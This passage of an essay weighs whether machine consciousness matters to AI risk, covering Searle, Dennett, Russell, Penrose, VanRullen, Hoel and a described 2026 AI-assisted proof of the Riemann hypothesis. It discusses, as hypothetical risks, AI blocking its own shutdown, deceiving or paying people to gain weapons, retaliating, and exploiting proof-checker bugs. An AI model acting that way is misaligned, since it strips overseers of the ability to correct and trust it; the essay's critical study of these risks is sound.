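The psychologist Steven Pinker raised an objection about motives that doesn't mention consciousness. In remarks that MIRI quotes, he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributed the urge to dominate to natural selection in one species of primate, and saw no reason why an intelligent machine should have it. MIRI agrees that intelligence and final goals are separate, but points to instrumental convergence. In the water example, a program that maximised the *town's* supply would also score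 higher if nobody could switch it off.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think there is a serious possibility that attempts to align AI with human values will fail, but they acknowledge that researchers are still investigating how strong Bostrom's argument is. They cite work by J. D. Gallow showing that some traditional versions of it may fail in standard decision theory if we assume total ignorance about an AI's goals. They also discuss the objection that countries seek power without destroying all their rivals. They reply that countries deter one another, which requires roughly comparable strength, and that people may be unable to deter a far more powerful machine. These are better grounds for doubting Bostrom than Searle's are, and a person could accept or reject any of them without a view about machine consciousness.

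### Predicting a machine without settling whether it has a mind

Engineers find it useful to talk about what a machine wants, even if such talk is literally false. Daniel Dennett explained why in *Intentional Systems* (1971), long before the dispute over Bostrom's book. He considers a person playing chess against a computer and describes three ways the person could predict its next move.

The player could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical events inside the machine. This would work in principle but take far too long. With the *design stance*, the player works through the program's instructions and assumes that the machine will follow them. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complicated for this, even for their designers. That leaves the *intentional stance*. The player ascribes to the computer goals, such as checkmate and capturing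 pieces, and information about the position, then works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it.

Such predictions are precarious, because they fail when the program has a flaw or the player isn't good enough to find the best move, but they are often the only practical kind. Dennett writes that a person can always refuse to treat the computer as having beliefs "and accept its checkmates". He says it makes no difference to the predictions whether we call what we ascribe to the computer "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". Similarly, when a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without settling what, if anything, it is like to be the mouse.

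Searle and Dennett agree here more than we might expect. In the 1971 paper, Dennett says that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it, and he denies that he has shown chess computers to have real beliefs. Searle similarly claims that a computer's psychology depends on an observer. But how useful the strategy is depends on the machine, so we can't beat Deep Blue by choosing to see it as a bad player.

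The stance also works on very simple things, so a thing isn't dangerous just because the stance works on it. Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming for longer when the concentration of glucose is rising and tumbling more when it is falling. We can predict this quite well by saying that the bacterium wants glucose, though it has no brain. It is also easy to fool, since it would keep following trails of glucose even if they all led to poison.

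More recent definitions of an agent therefore emphasise how reliably a system gets results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as goal-directed behaviour that keeps steering towards a target despite obstacles. Its example is a chess program that moves towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, and it says we need not assume the program "wants" to win. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses decision theory's definition of a rational agent as something that acts *as though* it had beliefs and preferences. It holds that a system needs three properties, each a matter of degree, to pose the dangers of loss of control, and it does not include consciousness among them.

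Some writers reserve the word "agency" for beings with minds, as Searle does, but still worry about AI. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that philosophers usually explain action by an agent's beliefs and desires, and that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. It infers that they seem to lack genuine agency, but still opposes building fully autonomous agents. At the other extreme, at least one of Cappelen and colleagues thinks that today's language models literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. Searle's premise is false if that view is right, and the water example is unaffected if it is wrong.

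### Are people the only danger?

Searle could make a better argument than the one about malice. A machine's goals come from people, so if the town runs out of water, somebody either wrote a careless objective or wanted that to happen. On this view the danger is human error or malice, both of which are very old, and calling it a danger from machines excuses the people responsible.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar argument in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the 2014 discussion to which Russell was replying. He imagines a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make with a 3-D printer. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists make many of these drones and kill people at random. In the other, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier asks whether the difference matters. He thinks the problem is the *actuator*, the device that acts on the physical world, and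 that talk of AI distracts people from the political work of controlling such devices.

Lanier is right that restrictions on killer drones would help whether teenagers or a program sent them. But if the victims have no reason to care who or what sent the drones, they can take no comfort in the sender's lack of a mind. The difference does matter to the police, because teenagers get tired, quarrel and fear prison, and a program does not. Lanier also assumes that we know which devices to control. A machine good enough at planning might get access to new ones by paying or deceiving people, though he was right that no program could do this in 2014.

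*Human Compatible* starts from almost the same premise as Searle but reaches the opposite conclusion. Russell writes that machines, "unlike humans, have no objectives of their own", so we have to supply them. If we give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than we are, it will achieve that objective, "and we lose". He credits this point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made it in 1960 after Arthur Samuel's draughts program had learned to play much better than Samuel. Wiener said that if we can't effectively interfere with a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire.

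Wiener's condition explains why this kind of human error might deserve special attention. An engineer who finds a mistake in a bridge can close the bridge. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty trading software made millions of automated trades over 45 minutes. People were responsible, though nobody at the firm wanted it to happen. The short duration is mildly reassuring, but the fear about superintelligence is that nobody would be able to end such an episode.

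Russell's own example is social media, where companies designed algorithms to maximise the chance that users click on what they see. He says the algorithms learned to change people's preferences because users with extreme political views are more predictable. He also blames them for the resurgence of fascism, a much bigger claim that needs much more evidence than the mechanism alone provides. But the mechanism does illustrate his point that a program doesn't need a mind to change people's preferences.

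A system that learns can also acquire a goal that nobody chose. People choose the training data and the scoring method, but the system may come to pursue something that merely went together with a high score during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

Tracing the danger back to people mostly reassigns the blame. It does rule out one story, which Russell rejects too, in which a machine with a perfectly good objective becomes conscious and starts to hate us. It affects what we should do, because keeping powerful machines away from malicious people would not protect us from error. We also have to check the objectives of machines built by people who mean well. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want, so that they ask permission and allow people to switch them off. This might prevent a dry town, but it would do little to stop somebody who deliberately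 built a different kind of machine.

Searle may be right that computers have no desires, but a machine can select harmful actions without them, so a lack of desires does not make machines safe in general.

### What the argument from missing ability would have to show

Russell also uses a thought experiment to argue that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". Suppose you analyse a program's code and predict that, when run, the program will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. If you then learn that running it will also create a form of consciousness, your prediction stays the same, because you based it on the code.

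This is a good reply to the argument from missing motives, but it doesn't answer the argument from missing ability, because it assumes a program that already has the ability. Someone who thinks that competence requires understanding, and that understanding requires consciousness, will say that no unconscious program could form such a plan. Russell asserts that no behaviour requires consciousness, but he has just said that in the area of consciousness "we really do know nothing". If that is so, we can't be certain that his assertion is true.

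The argument from missing ability is in one respect better than Searle's. A machine that can't plan can't carry out anyone's plan, including a wicked programmer's. If the argument succeeded, it would reassure us about much more than spontaneous revolt. For it to succeed, its defenders would have to show three things:

1. Overpowering humanity requires some task, such as long-range planning, original science or strategy against human opponents, that nothing can do well without understanding.
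2. The machines people build will lack understanding, along with anything else that would do the same job.
3. Machines can't make up for this weakness through speed, by running many copies, or with help from people.

People use understanding when they plan or do science, but that doesn't show that a machine would need it. Kasparov used understanding to play chess, and Deep Blue beat him without it. Natural selection produced the eye and the immune system without understanding, although it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of failures. Searle's argument doesn't show that a machine would need understanding either, because he set no limit on what a machine without a mind can do. Penrose does set a limit, but his argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't extend it to winning a war or designing a virus.

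Chalmers questions the second requirement. He says the argument for superintelligence does not require the machine to be a computer in the ordinary sense. If Penrose is right about the brain, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same non-computable processes. MIRI similarly argues that because the brain is a physical system, other physical systems should also be able to model their surroundings and choose actions by their likely consequences. These arguments are a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that it is very far off. If Penrose were right, the larger and larger digital computers that companies are now building would never become truly intelligent, and any danger from truly intelligent machines could be a century or more away.

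The third requirement gets the least attention. The head of a chemical company may know very little chemistry and rely on the company's chemists. A machine that was poor at one kind of thinking might likewise get people to do it by hiring, persuading or tricking them. The argument from missing ability therefore works only if the machine's weakness is broad and extends to using other people's understanding.

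Nobody has established all three. Each time a machine does something that was supposed to require understanding, defenders of the argument must either accept that the machine understands or find a harder task.

### Bishop's middle position

Mark Bishop, an AI researcher who campaigned against autonomous weapons, accepts the philosophical objections but still thinks AI might threaten humanity. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he responded to Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and supersede us, calling Hawking both wrong and right.

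He thinks Hawking is wrong because computers will never replicate all human mental faculties, and he gives three reasons. The first is Searle's Chinese room, which he takes to show that computers lack genuine understanding. The second is his own argument, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If a robot had conscious sensations as it interacted with the world, he says, then everything else, including his cup of tea, would also have to contain countless consciousnesses. He finds this absurd and concludes that the robot isn't conscious. The third is Penrose's argument that mathematical insight is not computational.

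Bishop agrees with Hawking that AI may be a threat, because even limited machines can be weapons. He is especially worried about robotic weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. When poorly designed systems of this kind confront one another, they could rapidly escalate a dangerous situation into a catastrophe, precisely because they lack human intelligence. He writes that one can regard AI as an existential threat without imagining that it will become more intelligent than people.

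Bishop therefore accepts that computers lack minds but denies that this makes them safe, which is a more careful position than Searle's. His example also shows that a lack of ability can itself be dangerous, since a soldier who understood the situation might hold fire when a bad program would shoot.

His case against Hawking's scenario is weaker. Of his three reasons, only Penrose's argument implies a limit on what computers can do. And even if computers never have every human faculty, they might still surpass us at nearly everything.

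Bishop also leaves open how a clash between badly designed weapons could threaten everyone on Earth. The harm would depend on what people had connected to them. Two swarms of drones could devastate a city, and two automated systems controlling nuclear missiles could do far worse. In Bishop's scenario, people must give the machines control of the weapons, whereas Bostrom's machine might acquire them for itself.

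### Could consciousness change the risk?

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales, so a system could in principle be high on one and low on the other. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. VanRullen argues that, to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence and doesn't depend on consciousness.

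VanRullen asks us to imagine a method, like the fairy's wand in *Pinocchio*, that makes an AI conscious without changing its intelligence. Used on a machine as intelligent as a mouse, it would produce a conscious machine that was still only as intelligent as a mouse, and so no threat to civilisation. VanRullen rated the AI systems of the time low in both intelligence and consciousness. His rating of their intelligence now looks wrong, but the thought experiment doesn't depend on it. A more serious difficulty is that it assumes consciousness can be added without changing intelligence, which is part of what is in dispute. VanRullen accepts that the two may be connected, and describes two scenarios in which consciousness would affect the risk.

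In the first scenario, which VanRullen calls *alignment by consciousness*, consciousness makes machines safer. Empathy means sharing another being's feelings, so it seems to require having feelings. A conscious AI might therefore be more reluctant to hurt people. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has gone further and called machines without this capacity "sociopathic". VanRullen says only that the scenario is conceivable, and notes that consciousness doesn't guarantee safety, since conscious humans are responsible for nuclear weapons and global warming.

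Erik Hoel (2026) argues nearly the reverse in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. He proposes designing AI so that no credible theory of consciousness could apply to it. He argues that an AI that knew it was not conscious would have no selfish moral reason to resist being switched off. A conscious AI, or one that believed it was conscious, might decide that its own welfare outweighed ours, or even that morality required it to replace us.

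This partly revives the argument from missing motives, because it identifies one motive that a lack of consciousness might remove. But the program that blocked the engineer's signal did so because this led to more output, not out of concern for its own welfare, and proof that it was unconscious would not have changed the score. Hoel's proposal would help most with machines that reason about their own moral status. He accepts that other alignment problems and deliberate misuse would remain.

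VanRullen adds that uncertainty about machine consciousness creates its own risks. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot is conscious might harm themselves or others for its sake. People who wrongly deny that an AI is conscious might mistreat it, and a powerful AI might then retaliate. In the second case, the machine could have the real malice that Searle thought impossible for computers. The remedies conflict, because one requires persuading people that the machine has no experiences and the other that it does.

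In his other main scenario, *conscious supremacy*, consciousness makes the danger greater. VanRullen adapts the term from the researcher Ken Mogi, who modelled it on "quantum supremacy", the point at which quantum computers do what ordinary ones practically cannot. Some scientists think consciousness helps people reason deliberately, form concepts and monitor their own thinking. If machines need consciousness to do these things well, current methods will eventually reach a limit, as the argument from missing ability implies.

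VanRullen doesn't find this reassuring. Companies competing to build more capable machines would have a strong incentive to find out what was missing and add it, and they might make something conscious without realising it. This assumes that the right computation can produce consciousness, which Searle and Penrose both deny. If they are right and the limit is real, digital computers could never get past it, though perhaps other kinds of machine could.

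The two scenarios could also both be true. Then no unconscious machine would be capable enough to destroy us, and every conscious one would care about us too much to try. VanRullen calls this "probably wishful thinking".

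## Penrose on machine takeover, chess and proof, 1995 to 2026

Penrose's work is the best support for the argument from missing ability, but he has said little about whether machines might take over. His books are about minds and physics. He has discussed the danger mostly in interviews and talks where someone else raised it, so it is easy to mistake an interviewer's words for his.

### Interviews and talks

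Penrose's most direct remark on machine takeover is from an interview in December 1995. *The ascendancy of man* (Patel, 1995) reports that critics had accused him of fighting for the specialness of human beings, which he denied. He said he rejected the idea of computers taking over the world because it was "unreal" and "not the right theory", not because he didn't want it to happen. The theory he meant was that computers could become aware by computing. He rejected takeover as part of a mistaken picture of the mind, but he didn't argue that a computer without awareness would be harmless. In the same interview he granted that computers can do many things people can't.

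Penrose also rejected the claim by some AI researchers that artificial neural networks, if trained for long enough, would develop "qualities which look like human understanding". He called this "simply wrong". Because of the words "look like", his prediction was about behaviour, and as he phrased it, it has failed, whatever goes on inside the networks. Today's chatbots are neural networks, and their answers look so much like understanding that people argue about whether they really understand.

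In 2012 a presenter for a University of Oxford podcast opened an interview with Penrose by mentioning "armies of robots taking over the world". Penrose didn't discuss the robots, but he recalled that a radio talk by the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin had prompted him to write *The Emperor's New Mind*. They had said that in the time it takes to walk across a room, two computers could communicate more to each other than the human race has in its whole history. Penrose said he could see their logic if what people do is computation, but he didn't think it was. He was therefore close to conceding that machines could far surpass us if minds are computers.

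Penrose told the same presenter that consciousness "actually does affect our behaviour", whereas some philosophers think it accompanies the brain's activity and changes nothing. Because he also thinks a computer can't reproduce that effect, a machine's results can count against his view in a way that they can't count against Searle's.

In May 2018 Penrose gave two talks on AI within four days. One was in Milan on the 12th, at a conference that led to the book *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (Penrose, Severino and colleagues, 2022). The physicist Fabio Scardigli, who edited the book, wrote in its introduction that "there is no danger" of intelligent machines taking over the world and destroying the human race. This is the most categorical reassurance published under Penrose's name, but it is Scardigli's summary of what follows from Penrose's view.

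Penrose gave his own answer three days later, when he delivered the opening keynote at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Someone in the audience asked about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI threatened our existence. According to the live captions in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018), Penrose said "it would become a worry" if people built devices that went beyond computers and used the physics on which, in his view, consciousness depends. So he saw a danger only in a kind of machine that nobody knows how to build. He thought such devices were far in the future and wondered whether the human race would survive long enough to build them.

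In the keynote, Penrose also thought AI on ordinary computers might well reach the level of the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain. He contrasted it with the cerebrum, the large folded part. A learner driver thinks through each movement consciously, and after a while the cerebellum takes over. It also controls a concert pianist's fingers, and as far as anyone knows it works without consciousness. This is a larger concession than it sounds, since a great deal of skilled human activity, including much of what a fighter pilot does, is unconscious in this way.

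In early 2020, on the *Roger Penrose* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that decides to get rid of its crew. Penrose said HAL seemed to think it was superior and so entitled to be in charge. He then discussed whether HAL was conscious, because if it was, switching it off might be wrong. He showed much more interest in people's possible obligations to such a machine than in the danger it might pose.

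The Spectator published another interview that December, *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (Fink, 2020), which reports that Penrose doubted machines would ever reach general intelligence. He joked that most of the predicted dates had already passed and that the experts "keep pushing it to later". His big concern was "that people will believe machines actually understand things". This is a sensible worry, since someone who trusts a machine too much may take bad medical or legal advice from it. But it fits awkwardly with his 1990 claim that sensitive questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked understanding. If that were so, people who talked to the machine would soon stop believing that it understood. Penrose told Fink that he had twice taken part in a Turing test, and that the computer had no answer when he typed "I believe we've met before", a line that a current chatbot handles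 easily.

Since at least the Geneva keynote, Penrose has wanted to change the name of the field. He says that intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness, so "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer for anything a computer does, and he suggested "artificial cleverness" instead. He used the phrase again in a later video interview, summarised by TubeGraph, and compared AI to mathematics students who cleverly repeat what they have learned without understanding it. Windows Central's headline, *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious" and shouldn't be considered intelligent*, gives the same view. Video quotations need some care, because Physics Forums user .Scott describes in *Not Penrose* a YouTube channel on which an AI-generated Penrose explains physics in phrases the real one doesn't use.

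Calling machines clever rather than intelligent doesn't make them any safer. Bostrom's argument is about skill at prediction and planning, which Penrose could call cleverness. Penrose's view is reassuring only if his other claim is also true, that cleverness without understanding will always fall well short of what people can do.

### Hawking and Deutsch

Hawking and Penrose shared the 1988 Wolf Prize for their joint theorems about black holes and the origin of the universe, but they disagreed about AI. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because people evolve slowly and could not compete with a machine that redesigned itself. The following year, answering questions on Reddit, he said the real risk was competence rather than malice, which is also the usual reply to Searle. Against Penrose, he relied on a different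 claim. In a 2016 speech in Cambridge, he said he saw "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can.

Penrose traced his disagreement with Hawking about AI to physics. In Geneva, two months after Hawking's death, he recalled that both men had once thought black holes destroy information, which would mean that quantum mechanics needs changing. Hawking later changed his mind. Penrose didn't, and his theory of consciousness also requires a change to quantum mechanics. He said he was sure that Hawking wouldn't have liked his ideas about AI. If Hawking was right about the physics, nothing known about the brain would prevent a computer from doing what it does. If Penrose is right, the brain has something that computers lack, but showing that computers can't become dangerous without it would take a further argument.

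David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, also thinks that AI lacks understanding, but for different reasons. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that people can create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that existing programs can't. He thinks a computer could do this, because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. In his view, nobody can write the program yet because nobody understands how creativity works, and he expects the answer to come from philosophy rather than from faster chips. Deutsch thinks a machine with this ability would be a person, as open to argument as other people and dangerous in the ways that people are. His reassurance therefore doesn't apply to a program that is very good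 at getting results but can't create explanations and isn't a person.

### The blocked chess position

Penrose has often used chess to illustrate a lack of understanding. In *Shadows of the Mind* he printed a position in which Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, had a safe wall of pawns. It captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. In March 2017 he offered the public a position of his own to mark the launch of the Penrose Institute, set up to study human consciousness through physics.

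White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind interlocking pawns on one side of the board, and only the bishops can move. All three bishops travel on dark squares, so they can never attack a king that stays on light ones. White keeps moving the king on light squares until each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the game is a draw. White only has to avoid two mistakes, capturing a rook and pushing the most advanced pawn (ChessBase, 2017).

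An average club player sees this quickly. Once we notice that only White can break the wall, we don't need to work out where the bishops might go. Conventional engines of the time searched through possible sequences of moves and scored the final positions, largely by counting pieces. Three free bishops produce an enormous number of sequences, and in nearly all of them Black is still far ahead on material. Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, where a queen is worth about nine. Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 pawns ahead after searching 34 half-moves deep. Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes, according to *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, an article on chess.com.

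These scores are badly wrong, but Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, pointed out that the same engines would easily hold the draw as White while displaying a hopeless score throughout. In a follow-up that Futility Closet (2020) quotes, Penrose agreed that Fritz and Stockfish "played correctly and achieved a draw", but maintained that they didn't understand the position. Only some programs on a low skill setting lost as Black, despite its huge material advantage. They gave up one bishop after another to avoid repeating the position, until White's pawn got through and became a queen.

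Friedel also found that Fritz 13 evaluated the position as a draw within seconds when he removed two of the bishops, which suggests that much of the problem was the size of the search. He thought the position was a poor test anyway, and offered a study he had published in 1992 in which White must give up even more material to draw. In that study the engine's wrong evaluation leads to a bad move, which is what a test of understanding should detect.

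Later programs have done better. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Tom Zahavy, trained a group of AlphaZero players to play in varied styles. Together they solved twice as many difficult puzzles as AlphaZero alone. The puzzles they solved included Penrose positions, though nobody had programmed in a rule about walls of pawns. Conventional engines have misjudged much simpler draws. A user's post on Lichess describes a drawn ending in which the black king sits near the corner where White's pawn needs to promote, yet Stockfish evaluates White as 4.1 pawns ahead. Programmers have little reason to fix such errors, because the positions rarely arise.

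Penrose had said in Geneva that this kind of failure can be fixed. When a program makes a stupid mistake, a person can often see which insight it lacked and turn that insight into an algorithm, so that the program won't make the mistake again. He called this an optimistic statement. But it weakens any reassurance we might draw from his chess examples, because he accepts that people can keep removing the weaknesses he finds. A blind spot also protects only people who can steer the contest into it, and someone who had to reach Penrose's position from the start of a game against Stockfish would lose long before getting there.

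### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a better test of Penrose's argument than chess, because he built his case on it. In their December essay *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede recount how AI systems solved one famous problem after another during 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Hundreds more results followed in October.

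On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an easy version. Suppose that each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. We would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the error never gets much bigger than the square root of the number we count up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

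Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs in explicit steps that a computer can check. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

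The number of checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Aaronson notes that some of them once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough incentive could exploit such a flaw. But he adds that none of the AI results with Lean certificates have had to be retracted, while several without them have. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, also released a 940-page draft proof. Torres (2026) says in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours. Penrose treats reliable insight as the mark of the human mathematician, but in this case people can rely on the machine-checked proof and not on the human's draft.

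Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted a solution in about 2035, though Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. Asked whether such an effort would succeed within 40 days, Claude had given a probability of 0.05%.

### Did the insight come from Alpöge?

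Many people, including Penrose, have thought that mathematics at this level requires conscious insight. If no computer is conscious, as he maintains, that claim is now very hard to defend. Its defenders can reply that the insight was Alpöge's. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Penrose gave a basis for this reply in 2018, when he told his audience that a person has to put their own understanding into the machine.

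Alpöge contributed a great deal. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he had the two of them working on combining two ideas he knew from a simpler setting. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he gives an example. Mathematicians had already proved a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis by counting repeated roots of an equation. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent to count, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should have length √X for a sum with X terms. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

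Other results are harder to credit to a human guide. In a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In August, Anthropic had published a result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude found as a by-product of an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

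Claude learned its mathematics from what people had written, but human mathematicians learn from books and teachers too, and no book contained this proof. That is a reply to anyone who says that all of Claude's understanding is borrowed. Häggström (2026) describes a different objection in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told him that AI can't be truly creative because it has never thought up a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström rightly calls this moving the goalposts, and the new standard would also rule out almost every mathematician who has ever lived.

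How the two of them shared the work matters less to the argument from missing ability than we might think. Even if Claude could not have finished alone, a person gladly gave it the help it needed.

### What the proof leaves untouched in Gödel's theorem

No AI proof could refute Penrose's derivation from Gödel's theorem, however, because it concerns what a fixed sound procedure can never establish. Lean's logic is a fixed set of rules, and the Riemann hypothesis turns out to be provable from them, so it was never an example of what such rules cannot prove. Penrose's argument also did not imply that a computer would fail on this or any other particular open problem. If Lean's rules are consistent, there will always be a Gödel sentence that nobody can prove by following them, however many theorems computers prove.

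Anyone who accepted the derivation before November 2026 can therefore still accept it, and its critics have the same objections as before, but it now seems to matter less. Penrose used it as evidence for a general faculty of understanding that people have, computers lack, and mathematicians need all the time. If a computer can help settle the hardest questions in number theory without that faculty, either mathematicians need it much less than he supposed or computers have something that serves the same purpose.

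Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could vouch for was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added. The proof shows that the hypothesis is true, so we now know that this system is consistent, and we learned it with a computer's help. Penrose could reply that we know this only if we trust the rules that Lean follows, and that trusting rules because we see why they work is what he means by understanding.

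This reply has some force. Two of the programs that checked the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false one. But that guarantee depends on set theory, so somebody has to trust set theory or a stronger theory that proves it consistent. Sooner or later people accept some axioms because they seem right, and they can be wrong. Mathematicians in the late nineteenth century relied on principles about sets that seemed just as obvious, until Bertrand Russell found in 1901 that they led to a contradiction. The trust Penrose describes is therefore real but fallible, and his derivation requires it to be infallible.

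Penrose's favourite illustration of going beyond the rules is a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. We begin with any whole number and write it using powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Then we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the first change turns 2² into 3³, which is 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. The next numbers are 41, 60 and 83. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, even though this one looks as if it will grow for ever. The number of steps it takes to get from 4 to 0 has more than 121 million digits.

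In Geneva, Penrose compared Goodstein's sequence to the tortoise and the hare, with subtraction as the tortoise. No computer could run through all the steps, and Peano arithmetic, which captures the usual method of proving things about all whole numbers, isn't strong enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. People can still see that it is true. The theorem is a good example of the limits of one system, but it doesn't show that people can do something computers can't. Mathematicians prove it using infinite numbers, which Lean's rules allow, so a computer can check the proof without taking any steps of the sequence, just as people can.

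Penrose does not appear to have commented publicly on the Riemann proof or the other AI results of 2026. Ganglani (2026) writes in *AI Cracked Gödel's Notebooks* that Penrose "isn't impressed", but that post is about using AI to decode Gödel's shorthand and appeared six days before Alpöge's announcement.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Some critics of the proof think it misses the point of mathematics. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) begins with David Hilbert's roughly century-old definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the sequence, so by Hilbert's standard Alpöge's 17 million lines are as good a proof as Euclid's.

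De Toffoli and Duede want a different standard, under which something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it. They say the AI proofs don't meet this condition. They argue that for most of history a mathematician couldn't prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then take in the same ideas, check them and use them elsewhere, so they didn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes, but warn that formal proofs are "no panacea for error".

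This complaint has some merit. Alpöge published no readable account alongside the code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will take years to work out the ideas in their own terms, and that they won't be satisfied until they have. They have already started, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

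Still, "empty" is too strong. We now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which we didn't know in October, and many other theorems are conditional on it. De Toffoli and Duede have described something that people want from mathematics and haven't yet received, but they haven't shown that the machine failed to prove the theorem. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), a mathematician's account, compares the moment to "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. People needed time to understand that move, but AlphaGo's win didn't depend on their understanding it.

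De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is about what human readers get from a proof, whereas the argument from missing ability is about what a machine can do. If a program designed a virus by a method that no biologist could follow, the virus would be no less infectious. A result that nobody understands is usually more worrying when the result is an action. Mathematicians could accept Alpöge's proof without following it because they had an exact statement of the theorem and a reliable way to check every step. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a business plan or a military strategy. If people can't follow the reasoning behind a machine's recommendation, they have to trust the recommendation or do without it.

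The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than twenty years, drew the opposite lesson to the one in De Toffoli and Duede's title. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as the result whose proof would be a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compares the situation to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't yet weapons-grade but could be enriched further by the same process.

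Yudkowsky's condition is also the main limit on what anyone can infer from the proof. A program working on a theorem can make as many attempts as it needs, easily check each one, and discard the failures without harm. Breaking into a computer is similar because the attacker soon sees whether a method works. Winning an election or a war is different because there are few chances to practise and the other side is watching.

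## Machine agents and claims of machine consciousness, 2022 to 2026

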